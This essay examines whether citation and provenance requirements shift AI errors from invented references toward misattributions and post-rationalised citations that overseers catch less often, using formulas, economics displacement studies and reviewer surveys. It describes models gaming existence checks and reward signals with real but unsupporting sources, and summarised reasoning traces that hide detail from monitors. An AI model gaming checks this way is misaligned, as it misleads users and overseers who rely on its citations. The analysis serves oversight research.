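# Do provenance requirements push AI errors toward forms overseers are less likely to catch?

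## What a provenance requirement asks for, and how it can fail

Provenance is the record of where something came from. For an AI system's output, it covers whatever shows the origin of a claim, such as the article behind a sentence or the experiment behind a number. A provenance requirement is a rule that the system must supply this record. The rule can come from a user's instruction to cite sources, the way a developer trains a model, a company's review procedure or a statute. The overseer, or checker, is the person or model that decides whether to accept the output.

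Overseers want provenance because a language model can write false sentences as fluently as true ones, and anyone given only the sentence has to research it from scratch to check it. To address this problem, OpenAI built an early system called *WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, 2021), a version of GPT-3 trained to search the web, copy out passages and write an answer that referred to them. Paid labelers compared pairs of answers, and their choices steered the system towards the kind they preferred. OpenAI required references because it is easier to judge whether passages support a claim than whether the claim is true, and easier to write down a procedure for doing so, which should make labelers agree with each other more often. Readers can also check the sources themselves.

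Each of these gains comes from checking whether a claim is supported instead of whether it is true. Nakano and colleagues saw the danger in this, because their procedure gave the model an incentive to pick references that labelers would find convincing, whether or not those references were a fair sample of the evidence.

Retrieval is the step in which a system fetches documents from a search engine or database and gives them to the model before it answers. Combining retrieval with a model in this way is called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) uses "post-training" to mean the training stages that turn a model that merely continues text into one that is useful to people. A reward model learns from human comparisons to give an answer a single score, which then serves as the target in training. A model judge is a language model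 that grades another model's output in place of a person.

### Five kinds of provenance

A citation names a source and should show that the source exists and supports the claim. The purposes of attribution listed in *A Survey of Large Language Models Attribution* (2023) include letting users check what a model has written and keeping the text close to its sources.

Requiring a quotation narrows the source to particular words. *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (Menick, Trebacz and colleagues, 2022) introduced DeepMind's GopherCite, which had to write its answer, then a document title, then a passage from that document. To keep the passage verbatim, the software allowed the model to write only text that occurred in the retrieved document. A rater must still judge whether the quoted words support the answer, but has a few lines to read instead of a whole page.

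A tool log lists the steps taken by an agent, a system that acts in many steps by running code, searching or editing files. According to *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (2026), nearly all logs hold the inputs and outputs in sequence, usually with timestamps and similar data. Agent logs may also include what each tool returned and which files or network addresses the agent touched. The case for requiring these logs is that a result alone doesn't show how the agent reached it. An agent that fixes a software bug may have understood the bug, or it may have copied the repair from the project's version history. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues argue in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) that the log is the only way to tell which it did.

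Article 12 of the European Union's AI Act, as published by the European Commission, requires high-risk systems to allow the automatic recording of events over their lifetime. For remote biometric identification, the record must include the database searched, the input that led to a match and the people who verified the result. These requirements do not apply yet. The *Article 12* page on artificialintelligenceact.eu gives starting dates of 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 for the two classes of high-risk system.

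A result file is the saved output of an experiment, such as a table of accuracy scores. It should show that a number in a report came from an actual computation. But an agent's folders may hold thousands of numbers, many of them similar, so finding the reported value somewhere among them is weak evidence of where it came from. Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026) argue in *Beyond fabrication* that the right question is which run produced the value.

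A reasoning trace is the text a model writes on its way to an answer. Overseers read it as an account of how the model reached its conclusion, which conflates several questions. *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes whether a trace is visible, whether it reflects the computation inside the model, and whether a monitor can use it to detect the behaviour in question. Evidence for one does not establish the others.

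How far a record can be trusted depends partly on who made it. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Agent Traces to Trust*, distinguish records that the surrounding software emits as the agent runs, links that a person or model infers afterwards, and statements the agent makes about itself. They rank these self-reports as weakest. A generated citation is a self-report, and so is any link that rests on a reasoning trace, because the trace is more text from the same model, not an observation of its workings. A tool log is stronger evidence, but of a narrower fact. It can show that the agent opened a document, but not whether the document supports what the agent then wrote. Wang and colleagues also found that descriptions of current logging systems seldom mention protection against later alteration, and without that protection a log is only as trustworthy as whoever keeps it.

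### One false claim, five versions

Suppose a patient asks an AI system about the antibiotic tetracycline, and the response includes the sentence "Milk has no effect on how well the body absorbs tetracycline." This is false because calcium in milk binds the drug, and much of the dose then passes through the gut unabsorbed. The table gives the answers to four questions that a checker can ask about each of five versions of this sentence, with the answer that exposes the problem in bold.

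| What comes with the claim | Does the item exist? | Does it support the claim? | Did it produce the claim? | Can the checker examine it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No source | **Nothing offered** | – | – | – |
| An invented source | **No** | No | No | No |
| A real source on the topic that does not say it | Yes | **No** | Possibly | Yes |
| A real source the model never used | Yes | Yes, in this example | **No** | Yes |
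| A source the checker cannot open | Perhaps | Unknown | Unknown | **No** |

An assertion without a source gives the patient no sign that anyone has looked the matter up, and a provenance requirement rules it out immediately.

Now the system adds a reference, complete with authors, journal and page numbers, to a clinical trial that never took place. This is fabrication. An existence check, which tests only whether the cited item is real, exposes it because a search for the title finds nothing. The check needs no knowledge of pharmacology, and a program can do much of it. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) describe invented references as relatively easy to spot in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*.

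In the next case, the reference leads to a real review article on food and the tetracycline family of antibiotics, but its passage on milk concerns doxycycline, a related drug that milk affects far less. The link opens, the title fits, and the words "milk" and "absorption" are on the page. This error is misattribution, and it passes both the existence check and a test of whether the page is about the right subject. For this reason, *Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) tests separately whether the link works, whether the content is relevant, and whether the content supports the specific facts, which is the only support check of the three.

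Support checks can be strict. *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models*, a 2021 paper, set out a standard procedure in which human raters decide whether the source document fully supports *all* the information in the response. Menick and colleagues told their raters to mark an answer as unsupported if they needed any further information to be convinced. Either standard, applied to the review article, would expose the error, provided the checker reads as far as the name of the drug. The same kind of error can occur with numbers, as when a report gives a model's accuracy as 91 per cent and that figure is in the result files but belongs to a different model.

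In the fourth version, the source exists and supports the claim, but the citation misstates how the system came by its answer. Wallat and colleagues call this post-rationalisation. For example, an old patient leaflet might wrongly say that milk makes no difference. The system produces the same claim from what it picked up in training, then searches for a source that agrees and cites the leaflet. The claim is also false, which support checks in general can miss because, as Menick and colleagues stress, a claim can have supporting evidence and be untrue. For Wallat and colleagues, a faithful citation must meet three conditions: the system retrieved the document, the document supports the statement, and the document had a causal effect on the statement.

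The causal condition is the hard one, because a faithful citation and a post-rationalised one can look identical on the page. A log helps in one direction, since a document that the system never fetched cannot have informed the answer during that run. Where the system did fetch it, someone has to run the system again with the document removed or altered and see whether the answer changes. GopherCite's format shows why the order of events does not settle the matter. With *c* standing for the retrieved documents, Menick and colleagues write the probability of an answer and its evidence as

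P(answer, evidence | question, *c*) = P(answer | question, *c*) × P(evidence | answer, question, *c*).

The model has the documents in its context when it writes the answer, so the documents may have shaped it. But it picks the quotation afterwards, to suit the answer. Menick and colleagues say their method does not try to guarantee that the evidence was the reason for the claim.

This matters less if the source is reliable, but a reader who sees a citation tends to assume that the system consulted the literature and reported what it found. A search for agreement will find a leaflet like this one for many false beliefs and skip everything that contradicts them.

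In the last version, the system cites a manufacturer's unpublished absorption study. The study may be real, and it may even report the opposite of the claim. The checker cannot tell, and must either reject a claim that could be sound or accept it on trust. Evidence can be uncheckable even when it is available. A checker may have only ten minutes for a log with thousands of steps, or lack the training to follow a page of pharmacokinetics. With reasoning traces, the checker may also be given something other than the evidence the requirement was meant to provide. Li and colleagues point out that a provider may release a summary instead of the raw trace, and that summarising can remove the hesitation and backtracking a monitor would need to see.

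Automatic tests do not always distinguish between the four questions. The link test that Onweller and colleagues use gives the same failing score to a missing page and a paywalled one.

### The claim under test

The worry is that provenance requirements push errors down this table. If a system that would have made a bare false claim is asked for a source, it would make the claim with a real but irrelevant article attached. If overseers check for invented sources, it would cite real ones that do not support its claim, or ones nobody can open. This is a causal claim, so it holds only if the requirement itself changes the form the errors take.

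Testing whether a provenance requirement makes errors harder to catch means tracking what happens to false claims once the requirement is in force. The system may drop a claim or correct it after reading a source, which is the purpose of the requirement. It may keep the claim and invent a reference, which an existence check can catch. Or it may keep the claim and attach a reference that passes the check. The worry is justified to the extent that the requirement moves claims into this last group that would otherwise have disappeared or been easy to catch. Counting misattributed citations does not measure this, because a system that isn't asked for sources attaches none, so almost any requirement will raise the count from zero.

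An audit finding that most of a system's bad citations point to real documents is not enough to show substitution, in which the requirement changes the system's behaviour so that it misattributes claims to real documents instead of inventing sources. Retrieval alone could produce this result, since a model that has been given real documents has little need to invent any. The provenance check could also produce it through a selection effect, because removing invented sources leaves misattributions as a larger share of the remaining errors even if the system behaves exactly as before.

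A causal test has to vary the provenance requirement and hold everything else constant. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (Naboulsi, 2026) describes such a test for invented references. The model's weights, the numbers set by training, stay the same, while one prompt asks for citations and another does not. A third prompt asks for a longer answer without mentioning citations, because asking for sources also tends to lengthen the answer, and a longer answer has more room for error. This design shows only how the request affects a finished model. It can't establish reward hacking, in which a model scores well on the measure used in training while doing worse at what the measure stands for, because that is a claim about how the model came to be that way. To show that rewarding citations during training causes the errors, Naboulsi notes, someone has to change the reward and train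 the model again.

To answer this question, an experimenter can compare a provenance requirement with no requirement, and a requirement enforced by an existence check with an unenforced one. In both comparisons, the experimenter has to sort the errors by form instead of reporting a single error rate. Whether the new errors are harder to catch depends on the checkers as much as the models, so someone also has to give the outputs to checkers and count the errors they miss.

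## How checking one kind of error can increase another

If an audit finds that most of a system's bad citations point to real documents, the result may reflect substitution, a selection effect, the use of retrieval, or less careful checking by an overseer who sees a citation, and each of these calls for a different response.

### Four explanations for one audit result

If there is only a selection effect, the system makes the same errors as before but fewer get through, so the overseer is better off even though a larger percentage of those that get through are hard to catch.

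Retrieval changes the mix of errors before any checking starts, and it adds new ones when the search returns the wrong documents. According to *A Visionary Look at Vibe Researching* (2026), which discusses research done through AI agents, an agent has no principled way to discount an irrelevant document, because anything the search returns looks legitimate. The agent cites it as if it supported the claim, and does the same with a paper that newer work has superseded. It is less clear whether these errors are harder to catch. In one passage, the paper describes retrieval errors as somewhat easier to detect than invented content, and in another as potentially subtler, since the cited source exists, but it supports both claims with argument rather than measurement.

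A system can give a wrong answer even when it retrieves a relevant document. *Classifying and Addressing the Diversity of Errors in Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems* (2025) describes a question about how much a company called Green Fields raised through large-scale financing in December 2018. The retrieved text has information about 2018 but nothing about fundraising, and the system answers that the company raised no money. A citation for that answer would lead to a real document about the right year. As *Detecting and Repairing Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) points out, working from retrieved text reduces invented content without eliminating it, and the reader cannot tell which sentences came from the source. These remaining errors would occur even if nobody checked citations.

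Overseers may also stop reading the sources when they see a tidy reference or know that software has already tested the links, and so miss misattributions that a closer reading would have exposed. *How Do LLMs Cite?* (2026) warns that a citation that played no part in producing an answer creates "a misleading facade of credibility" and could, in law and medicine, lead to misplaced trust. This is a possible risk, and how closely reviewers actually read would have to be measured.

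### Counting the errors that get through

A small model shows how much these effects matter. Take a batch of answers from a system that already cites sources, containing F fabrications and M misattributions. The overseer introduces a check that catches fabrications at rate dF and misattributions at rate dM. In response, the system turns a share s of its fabrications into misattributions. A further share r disappears, because the system drops the claim or corrects it. The number of undetected errors is then

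F(1 − s − r)(1 − dF) + (M + sF)(1 − dM).

The first part counts the remaining fabrications that the check misses. The second counts the misattributions it misses, both the original ones and those that used to be fabrications.

The numbers below are invented for illustration. The batch has 12 fabrications and 8 misattributions. An existence check catches 95 per cent of fabrications but only 10 per cent of misattributions, which are caught when the person opening a link happens to notice that the page is about something else.

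| Scenario | Fabrications that pass | Misattributions that pass | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No check | 12 | 8 | 20 |
| Check, with no change in behaviour | 0.6 | 7.2 | 7.8 |
| Check; 40% of fabrications disappear | 0.36 | 7.2 | 7.56 |
| Check; 50% become misattributions and 40% disappear | 0.06 | 12.6 | 12.66 |
| Check; all become misattributions | 0 | 18 | 18 |

In the second row, the selection effect alone raises the share of misattributions among the errors that pass from 40 to 92 per cent, although fewer misattributions pass than before.

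With s = 0.5 and r = 0.4, about 12.7 errors pass. The check now blocks 7.3 errors compared with 12.2 when behaviour stays the same, so substitution has cost the overseer about two-fifths of the gain. Rearranging the formula shows where the loss comes from:

F(1 − dF) + M(1 − dM) + sF(dF − dM) − rF(1 − dF).

The first two terms are the errors that would pass if behaviour stayed the same. The third is the additional errors that pass because of substitution, here 5.1, and it depends on the gap between the two catch rates. If the overseer could catch misattributions as reliably as fabrications, this term would be zero. The last term is the reduction from prevention, which is only 0.24 errors because the check would have caught nearly all of those fabrications anyway. Prevention does save the overseer the work of catching them.

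Even if every fabrication became a misattribution, 18 errors would pass, fewer than the 20 that pass without the check. The check cannot make the result worse in this model, because the model assumes that each fabrication becomes at most one misattribution and that the check never makes the overseer less vigilant.

### What would make the check do harm

The assumption about vigilance is easier to doubt, because the figure of 20 supposes that an overseer without the check catches nothing. A wary reader who knows that nobody has tested the links might look up some of the sources and catch, say, 40 per cent of both kinds of error, leaving 12. If the same reader relaxes because of the check and catches only the errors it catches, about 12.7 pass once substitution is included, which is more than without the check. The break-even point is an unaided catch rate of about 37 per cent. Without substitution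 it would be 61 per cent, so substitution and reduced vigilance are more dangerous together than either is alone.

Displacement can also increase the total number of errors. *Can Enforcement Backfire?* (Yang, 2008) models how this happens with smuggling. An importer that would owe tariffs of T on all its goods smuggles a fraction g of them. This saves Tg and costs cg² + K, where K is a fixed cost, such as setting up a front company, and c determines how fast bribes and legal risks grow as the importer smuggles more. The most profitable fraction is g = T/2c, so a method with a lower c leads to more smuggling. Suppose a second method has a lower c than the first but a higher fixed cost, which initially deters the importer from using it. If the government cracks down on the first method, the importer may switch to the second, in which case it will smuggle more than before the crackdown.

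The equivalent for citations would be a system that has become good at finding plausible real papers and attaches them to false claims it would otherwise have left out. In the example where half the fabrications become misattributions, the check would do more harm than good if each of those six fabrications were replaced by more than about 2.4 misattributions.

Counting errors also treats them as equally harmful. A reader who looks up an invented source will discover the problem, while one who finds a real paper on the right subject may repeat the claim. In the same example, the check would again leave people worse off if an undetected misattribution did more than about 2.6 times the harm of an undetected fabrication.

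### Rewarding only what can be measured

Economists explained why an agent might respond this way well before language models existed. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, considered an employer who pays a worker to do several things but can measure only some of them. One example was a proposal to pay teachers according to their students' test scores, which supporters thought would make teachers work harder. Opponents expected teachers to neglect curiosity, creative thinking and writing to teach the basic skills on the test.

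In the model, a teacher divides effort between basic skills (task 1) and higher-order thinking (task 2), at a personal cost C that depends on both. The school has a noisy measure of the first task and none of the second, and pays a bonus at rate *a* on what it can measure. If the teacher would put some effort into both tasks, the best rate for the school is

*a* = (B₁ − B₂C₁₂/C₂₂) / [1 + ρσ²(C₁₁ − C₁₂²/C₂₂)].

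B₁ and B₂ are the value to the school of a little more effort on each task. C₁₁ and C₂₂ measure how quickly the burden of extra effort on a task rises as the teacher does more of it. The denominator reflects the noise in the measure (σ²) and the teacher's dislike of risk (ρ), which would reduce the bonus even with only one task.

The best bonus for test results depends on C₁₂, which measures how much harder effort on one task makes extra effort on the other. When C₁₂ is positive, the tasks compete, so a bonus for test results draws effort away from teaching students to think. The school should then pay a smaller bonus, and in extreme cases the best rate is negative. When C₁₂ is negative, work on one task makes the other easier, and the school has more reason to pay for test results.

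Holmstrom and Milgrom also describe a case in which any bonus is a mistake. A homeowner can measure whether a builder finishes on time but not whether the builder works carefully. The builder is willing to do a certain amount of work for a flat fee and doesn't mind how it is split between speed and care. Even the smallest bonus for finishing on time then gives the builder a reason to put all their effort into speed. If careless work is worthless, the homeowner is better off paying only the flat fee.

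An existence check on citations measures whether a system produces a real source, but not whether that source supports the claim. Whether these two tasks compete depends on how the system works. If it has to read an article before citing it, it has already done much of the work of finding out whether the article supports the claim, so rewarding real sources could improve support as well. If it can pick a promising title from a list of search results, reading the article is extra work that is not rewarded. The theory therefore predicts that an existence check will backfire for systems that can find a real source without learning what is in it, but not necessarily for others.

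One remedy Holmstrom and Milgrom identify is for an employer to give the easily measured tasks to one worker, with strong incentives, and the hard-to-measure tasks to another. For citations, that would mean separating the job of finding real sources from the job of judging whether they support the claim.

### Displacement among people

Several studies of tax, public works, customs and accounting have looked for this kind of displacement in people and firms. The closest parallel to an existence check comes from *Dodging the Taxman* (Carrillo, Pomeranz and Singhal, 2017), which examined almost 8,000 notices that Ecuador's tax authority sent to firms in 2011 and 2012. Each firm had reported less revenue than the authority could trace through other records, such as customers' purchase reports and credit card sales. The authority asked for amended returns for past years, so the firms could change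 what they reported but not what they had earned or spent.

Only 10 to 20 per cent of the firms filed an amendment. When the authority included its own revenue figure in the notice, firms that raised their reported revenue added 93 cents for every dollar of the gap, and more than a third of amending firms matched the figure exactly. But firms also reported 96 cents in additional costs for every dollar of revenue they added, so their taxable profit rose by less than four cents per dollar of the gap. They most often put the new costs under "Other Administrative Costs", which is hard to verify. To tell genuine costs from false ones, the authority would have needed the full audits that the cross-check was supposed to replace.

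Carrillo and colleagues compared each firm's returns before and after the notice, without an explicit control group. The comparison is still persuasive, because firms that received no notice almost never amended old returns. They think it unlikely that the main explanation is firms correcting honest mistakes, by adding forgotten sales along with the real costs of making them, partly because 28 per cent of the notified firms had originally reported no revenue at all. Some of the added costs may still have been genuine, because in their model a firm that hides sales also has a reason to hide costs, so that it looks smaller and its profit rate looks normal.

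Olken (2007), in *Monitoring Corruption*, ran a randomised experiment, the strongest design among these studies. In 608 Indonesian villages that were about to build roads with government money, Olken chose some at random and told them that government auditors would definitely inspect the project, compared with the usual chance of about 4 per cent. Engineers later dug samples from the roads, surveyed local prices and asked villagers about wages to estimate what each road had cost. In villages without the guaranteed audit, 27.7 per cent of the reported spending on the main road items was missing, compared with 19.2 per cent in audited villages. Olken estimates that the audits reduced missing spending by about eight percentage points overall.

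The auditors examined the accounts and the road, but not who had been hired to build it. In audited villages, relatives of village officials were eight percentage points more likely to have paid work on the project, and relatives of the project's head were 14 points more likely. Across all households, 30 per cent had such work. Officials may have replaced theft with nepotism, or they may have hired people they trusted because they wanted a better road. Olken found some evidence against the second explanation. Villagers with many social ties, who might also be reliable workers, did not gain jobs in the same way, and officials' relatives were more likely to get the better-paid skilled work. Olken calls this evidence suggestive and "by no means definitive". Even if nepotism did increase, the audits still reduced theft.

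Two other findings from the road projects are relevant to provenance. Almost all the missing money came from inflated quantities, even in villages without a guaranteed audit, while reported unit prices, which are easy to verify, were close to the real ones. The auditors also found problems in 90 per cent of the villages they visited, but most were procedural, such as missing receipts or tender documents. Villages with worse paperwork tended to have more missing money, but the paperwork problems were seldom enough to prove theft.

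In the Philippines, displacement may have cancelled out the gain. The government paid private inspectors to examine imports from nine Asian countries or territories before they left port, but exempted shipments worth less than $5,000. Importers avoided inspection by splitting up their shipments or understating their value. In 1990 the government lowered the limit to $2,500 and then to $500. Yang compared imports from the nine with imports from everywhere else, which faced no inspections. Relative to those other imports, the share from the nine arriving in shipments worth $500 to $5,000 fell by 1.7 percentage points, and the share going to export processing zones, where goods were exempt from duty and inspection, rose by 2.7 points.

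Combined with a negligible change in shipments below $500, the two changes increased use of the loopholes by about one point, which Yang could not distinguish from zero. The shift was larger for goods with high tariffs, which suggests that importers wanted to avoid duty and not just inspection delays. Some importers may have moved to the zones legally. Yang estimates that the reform cost the government a net $36.8 million over 15 months, but its costs included $28.0 million in fees for the extra inspections. The estimate of lost duty also relies on the uncertain increase in loophole use, so the evidence for complete displacement is stronger than the evidence that the reform made evasion worse.

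Accounting is the weakest of the four cases. A company can inflate its profits by adjusting accruals, accounting entries that depend partly on managers' estimates, such as how much customers will eventually pay. It can also change its real operations, by cutting research and advertising or offering discounts to bring sales forward. These real changes cost shareholders more, but auditors are less likely to question them. Cohen, Dey and Lys (2007), in *Real and Accrual-based Earnings Management in the Pre- and Post-Sarbanes Oxley Periods*, followed 8,157 firms from 1987 to 2005. After the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 tightened US financial reporting rules, their measure of accrual manipulation fell and their measure of real manipulation rose. Firms that had barely reached an earnings target showed the same pattern.

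Cohen and colleagues compared firms before and after the Act, with no unaffected firms for comparison, and Congress passed the Act amid accounting scandals that could have changed managers' behaviour by themselves. They say they cannot tell whether the Act caused the decline in accrual manipulation, or what happened to manipulation overall. Both measures are also indirect, because they count whatever a statistical model of normal accruals or spending fails to explain.

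Later work has made the finding less certain. Pincus, Wu and Hwang (2020), in *Did Accrual Earnings Management Decline and Real Earnings Management Increase Post-SOX?*, supported many of the original conclusions but found that the trends depended on some research design choices and that the substitution was weaker after the Act. *Earnings management in the short and long term post regulation periods* found that real manipulation fell after the new rules, while accrual manipulation fell at first and later returned to its old level.

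These studies give reason to expect displacement from a partial check, but its size varies widely and seems to depend on how good the next available option is. An Ecuadorian firm could cancel out its added revenue by filling in another line on the same form. An Indonesian official who could no longer pad the accounts could give a relative a job, which was probably worth less.

### From people to models

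The firms and officials in these studies knew about the check and had something to lose. The firms also knew their own sales. A language model that attaches the wrong paper to a claim, by contrast, may be unable to tell that the paper is wrong, in which case the check didn't cause the error. Whether a check can change a model's behaviour depends on how information about the check reaches the model.

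Checking for one kind of error during training can increase another. If a developer's reward includes a check that cited sources exist, answers with real sources score higher and the model becomes more likely to produce them. But if the reward doesn't also depend on support, a real paper that doesn't back the claim scores as well as one that does. The model doesn't have to intend to deceive or know about the check, because training reinforces whatever scored well. Experiments that vary the reward could test whether citation rewards have this effect in practice.

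A model whose weights are fixed can respond only to its prompt and context. If an overseer checks the finished answers and never reports the results back, the model keeps making the same mix of errors, and the mix that survives changes only because the check removes some kinds more often than others. Telling the model that someone will test every link could change the errors it makes, because it sees the instruction before writing. The Ecuadorian notices suggest that the wording of such an instruction matters. In the first round, the authority told firms only that it had found a discrepancy, and those that raised their reported revenue added 36 cents per dollar of the gap, compared with 93 cents when they knew the authority's figure. A prompt that describes the check might likewise have more effect than one that only asks for sources. However, *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations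 in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) concludes from earlier work that prompting alone does not produce reliable citations, so an instruction may fail to prevent many errors, whether or not it shifts any into other forms.

Software around a model can produce substitution without any training. Suppose a program rejects every answer with a dead link and asks the model to try again. A false claim that first came with an invented paper may come back with a real one, and the program will accept it. This can happen even if the program never tells the model why it rejected the first attempt, because it keeps asking until an answer passes. Choosing between models by counting dead links can have a similar effect, because a model that misattributes claims to real papers will score better than one that invents papers, even if both make the same number of false claims.

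## What human reviewers check

If provenance requirements lead an AI to replace fabrications with misattributions, the harm depends on the difference in how often overseers catch each. For a human overseer, catching either error starts with looking up the source. Catching a misattribution also requires checking whether the source supports the claim. That takes more work, so misattributions should be harder to catch, but how much harder depends on what reviewers actually do.

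### What peer reviewers say they do

Peer reviewers are a demanding test case because they are experts who have agreed to look for faults. *Rethinking Inline Citation Verification in Scholarly Communication* (Fang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) begins with the 2026 reviewer guidelines of six leading conferences in AI and human-computer interaction. Most asked reviewers to judge how a paper relates to earlier work. Only one, the AI conference ICLR, encouraged them to look up citations, and it didn't specify which ones or how many. None explained how to assess whether a citation supports the sentence it is attached to.

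Fang and colleagues then interviewed 12 reviewers, half from each field, whom they found through their own contacts. The reviewers generally treated citations as a low priority and checked a few. One thought that perhaps three to five of every hundred citations in a paper really mattered. They looked more closely at works cited to define the research gap or for comparison with the best existing methods, and skipped background citations if the argument seemed reasonable or matched what they already knew. Some considered accuracy the authors' job. One said that 90 per cent of citations outside a reviewer's own field "can't be verified".

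For a larger sample, they emailed people with papers at two 2026 conferences, CHI in HCI and AAAI in AI. Only 4.25 per cent of those contacted from CHI and 2.84 per cent from AAAI completed the survey. After they removed people who failed attention checks or had never reviewed, 203 remained. The sample also excluded researchers in China, because the gift-card service could not pay them. Reviewers who care about citations were probably more willing to answer 49 questions, many of them about citations, and people tend to exaggerate their own diligence, so the answers may well overstate how diligent reviewers are as a group.

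In the survey, reviewers rated how thoroughly they verify seven types of citation to unfamiliar work, on a five-point scale from "I do not verify them" to "I verify them in almost all cases". Few chose the top answer. The table compares each type with background citations, using odds ratios calculated from the coefficients of Fang and colleagues' statistical model. A figure of 3.6 for checking means that the odds of a reviewer giving a higher answer were 3.6 times the odds for background citations.

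| Type of citation | Rated importance | Reported checking |
|---|---|---|
| Background | 1 | 1 |
| Methodology: a technique the paper uses | 4.8 | 3.6 |
| Comparison: data to set results against | 4.1 | 2.9 |
| Theory: an equation the paper uses | 2.3 | 2.2 |
| Other relevant work, including statements the author agrees with | 3.7 | 2.1 |
| Critique of the cited work | 1.3* | 1.3* |
| Data used for other purposes | 1.6 | 0.9* |

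*Not statistically distinguishable from background citations.

These ratios show which citations get more attention, but not what share of citations anyone opens. The question was also about "verifying" in general, so a reviewer who searched for the title could have given the same answer as one who read the cited paper.

Most of the obstacles that reviewers reported make it harder to check whether a source supports a claim. Of the 203 reviewers, 178 (88 per cent) chose time as an obstacle. Another 63 per cent had trouble finding the exact statement in the source, 47 per cent mentioned the mental effort, 43 per cent unfamiliarity with the field, 40 per cent lack of access to the cited paper, and 37 per cent not knowing why the authors had chosen it. Searching for a paper's title to confirm that it exists takes some time but avoids nearly all the other obstacles. When the survey asked what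 tools they would like, 72 reviewers wanted help finding the supporting passage, 38 wanted help judging whether the claim was faithful to it, and only 15 wanted a check that the citation exists. In interviews for *When Should I Trust This?* (2026), a study of how chatbots could signal whether an answer is reliable, ordinary users similarly suggested showing the relevant excerpt from a source to make checking easier.

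Reviewers cannot check many citations against the source because they cannot get the full text. *Ref Verifier* (Mocan, Angermeir and Kreitz, 2026) presents a tool that looks for free copies of cited papers. It found the full text of 57.6 per cent of 992 references (86 per cent in computer science but only 35 per cent in biomedicine). Most of the missing papers had no free copy online. A reviewer with a university subscription could open more of them. Without access to a paper, a reviewer can still confirm in a bibliographic database that it exists.

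### Reviewers miss fabrications too

Most reviewers surveyed for *GHOSTCITE* (Xu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) said they did not check references carefully, even though checking that a reference exists is comparatively easy. The survey received 94 valid responses from researchers, 30 of whom answered questions about reviewing. Of those 30, seven said they checked the reference section carefully, 18 skimmed it and five did not look at it. The study's headline figure, that 76.7 per cent of reviewers do not check references thoroughly, combines the last two groups. With so few people, the true share could easily be anywhere from about 59 to 88 per cent, even if the sample were random. It was not random, because Xu and colleagues recruited through social media and direct emails.

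Half the reviewers said they had rarely or never clicked a link in a submission's bibliography to confirm that a paper existed, and only two did so frequently. When asked what they looked for in a reference list, they most often chose missing related work, which received 28 of the 53 selections. Whether the papers exist received about ten. The question offered no option for whether the papers support the claims, so the survey does not measure how many reviewers look for misattribution.

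Xu and colleagues did ask researchers whether they confirm that a paper they cite contains the claim they attribute to it. Of the 84 who answered, 48 said they do so every time. But 38 of the 84 said they sometimes cite a paper from its abstract or title when they cannot get the full text. Some may count reading an abstract as confirmation, but the two answers are inconsistent enough to cast doubt on self-reported checking. Xu and colleagues also warn that respondents may overstate how careful they are.

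A smaller survey had more favourable results. Of the 11 experienced reviewers who tried the citation checker built by Mocan and colleagues, six said they often inspect cited sources, three sometimes and two rarely. "Inspect" could again mean anything from opening a page to reading it, and reviewers who agree to test a citation checker may not be typical.

Some invented references get past reviewers and into print. Xu and colleagues examined 2.2 million citations in papers from eight AI and security conferences between 2020 and 2025, and found 603 that they could not trace to any real work. *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (2026) describes a larger study that found 4,046 fabricated citations in 2,810 biomedical papers. Both counts include only what reviewers missed, so nobody can calculate a catch rate from them without knowing how many fabrications reviewers caught before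 publication.

Some fabricated references are also harder to expose than those with invented titles. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026), an examination of references in computing education research, found 17 that combined a real title with the wrong authors, venue or year. Such cases often took more manual work than anyone could expect of a reviewer, and many references that first looked suspicious turned out to be ordinary errors or mismatched records. Xu and colleagues needed 16 people for about a month to resolve 2,530 references that their software had flagged. Checking whether a reference exists takes longer when a search returns a close match than when it returns an exact match or nothing.

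### Is selective checking good enough?

Reviewers can argue that it is reasonable to check selectively. The average CHI paper had more than 80 citations in 2024, up from about 15 in the 1980s, according to figures cited by Fang and colleagues. Checking 80 at five minutes each would take nearly seven hours. If only a few affect the paper's conclusions, it makes sense to concentrate on those. The survey partly supports this argument, since methodology and comparison citations ranked highest for both importance and checking.

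However, the match is not complete. Reviewers rated citations for other data as more important than background citations but did not report checking them any more thoroughly. Citations for other data include those for borrowed figures, which can easily describe a different population or system from the one the sentence is about.

Reviewers also don't seem to check citations because they doubt them. Fang and colleagues found that each extra point on a five-point scale of trust in citations went with about 1.4 times the odds of reporting more thorough checking, the opposite of what we would expect if doubt prompted the checks. Reviewers who check may find that most citations are sound and come to trust them, or conscientious people may simply give higher answers to both questions. Years of reviewing experience made no detectable difference. One interviewee opened references mainly to learn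 about the research, which is not a way of finding the citations most likely to be wrong.

A more serious problem is how reviewers decide what to skip. Reviewers who skip a citation because the sentence sounds reasonable will miss misattributions that attach a real paper to a plausible claim. Background claims can do harm too. Fang and colleagues give the example of a short letter from 1980, which reported that addiction was rare among hospital patients given narcotic drugs. Researchers have cited it more than 1,700 times, often as evidence that opioids are not addictive. A 2017 analysis found that fewer than a fifth of the citations mentioned that the letter covered only hospital patients. Each reviewer who let one of these citations through might have been right that it hardly affected the paper under review, but together they helped spread a false impression.

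The argument explains why reviewers cannot check everything and gives some reason to think they protect the claims a paper depends on most. It does not show that errors in the citations they skip are rare or harmless. Someone would have to check a sample of those citations to find out.

### What institutions test for

Institutions have concentrated on fabricated references, which are easier to define and prove than real references that don't support the text. *Testing Our Foundations* notes that some computing education venues now list fabricated references as grounds for rejecting a paper without review, and that arXiv, a server where researchers post papers before publication, has proposed long bans for authors who submit them. These rules give an author who relies on an AI system a much stronger reason to make sure that every reference exists than to make sure that each one supports its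 sentence.

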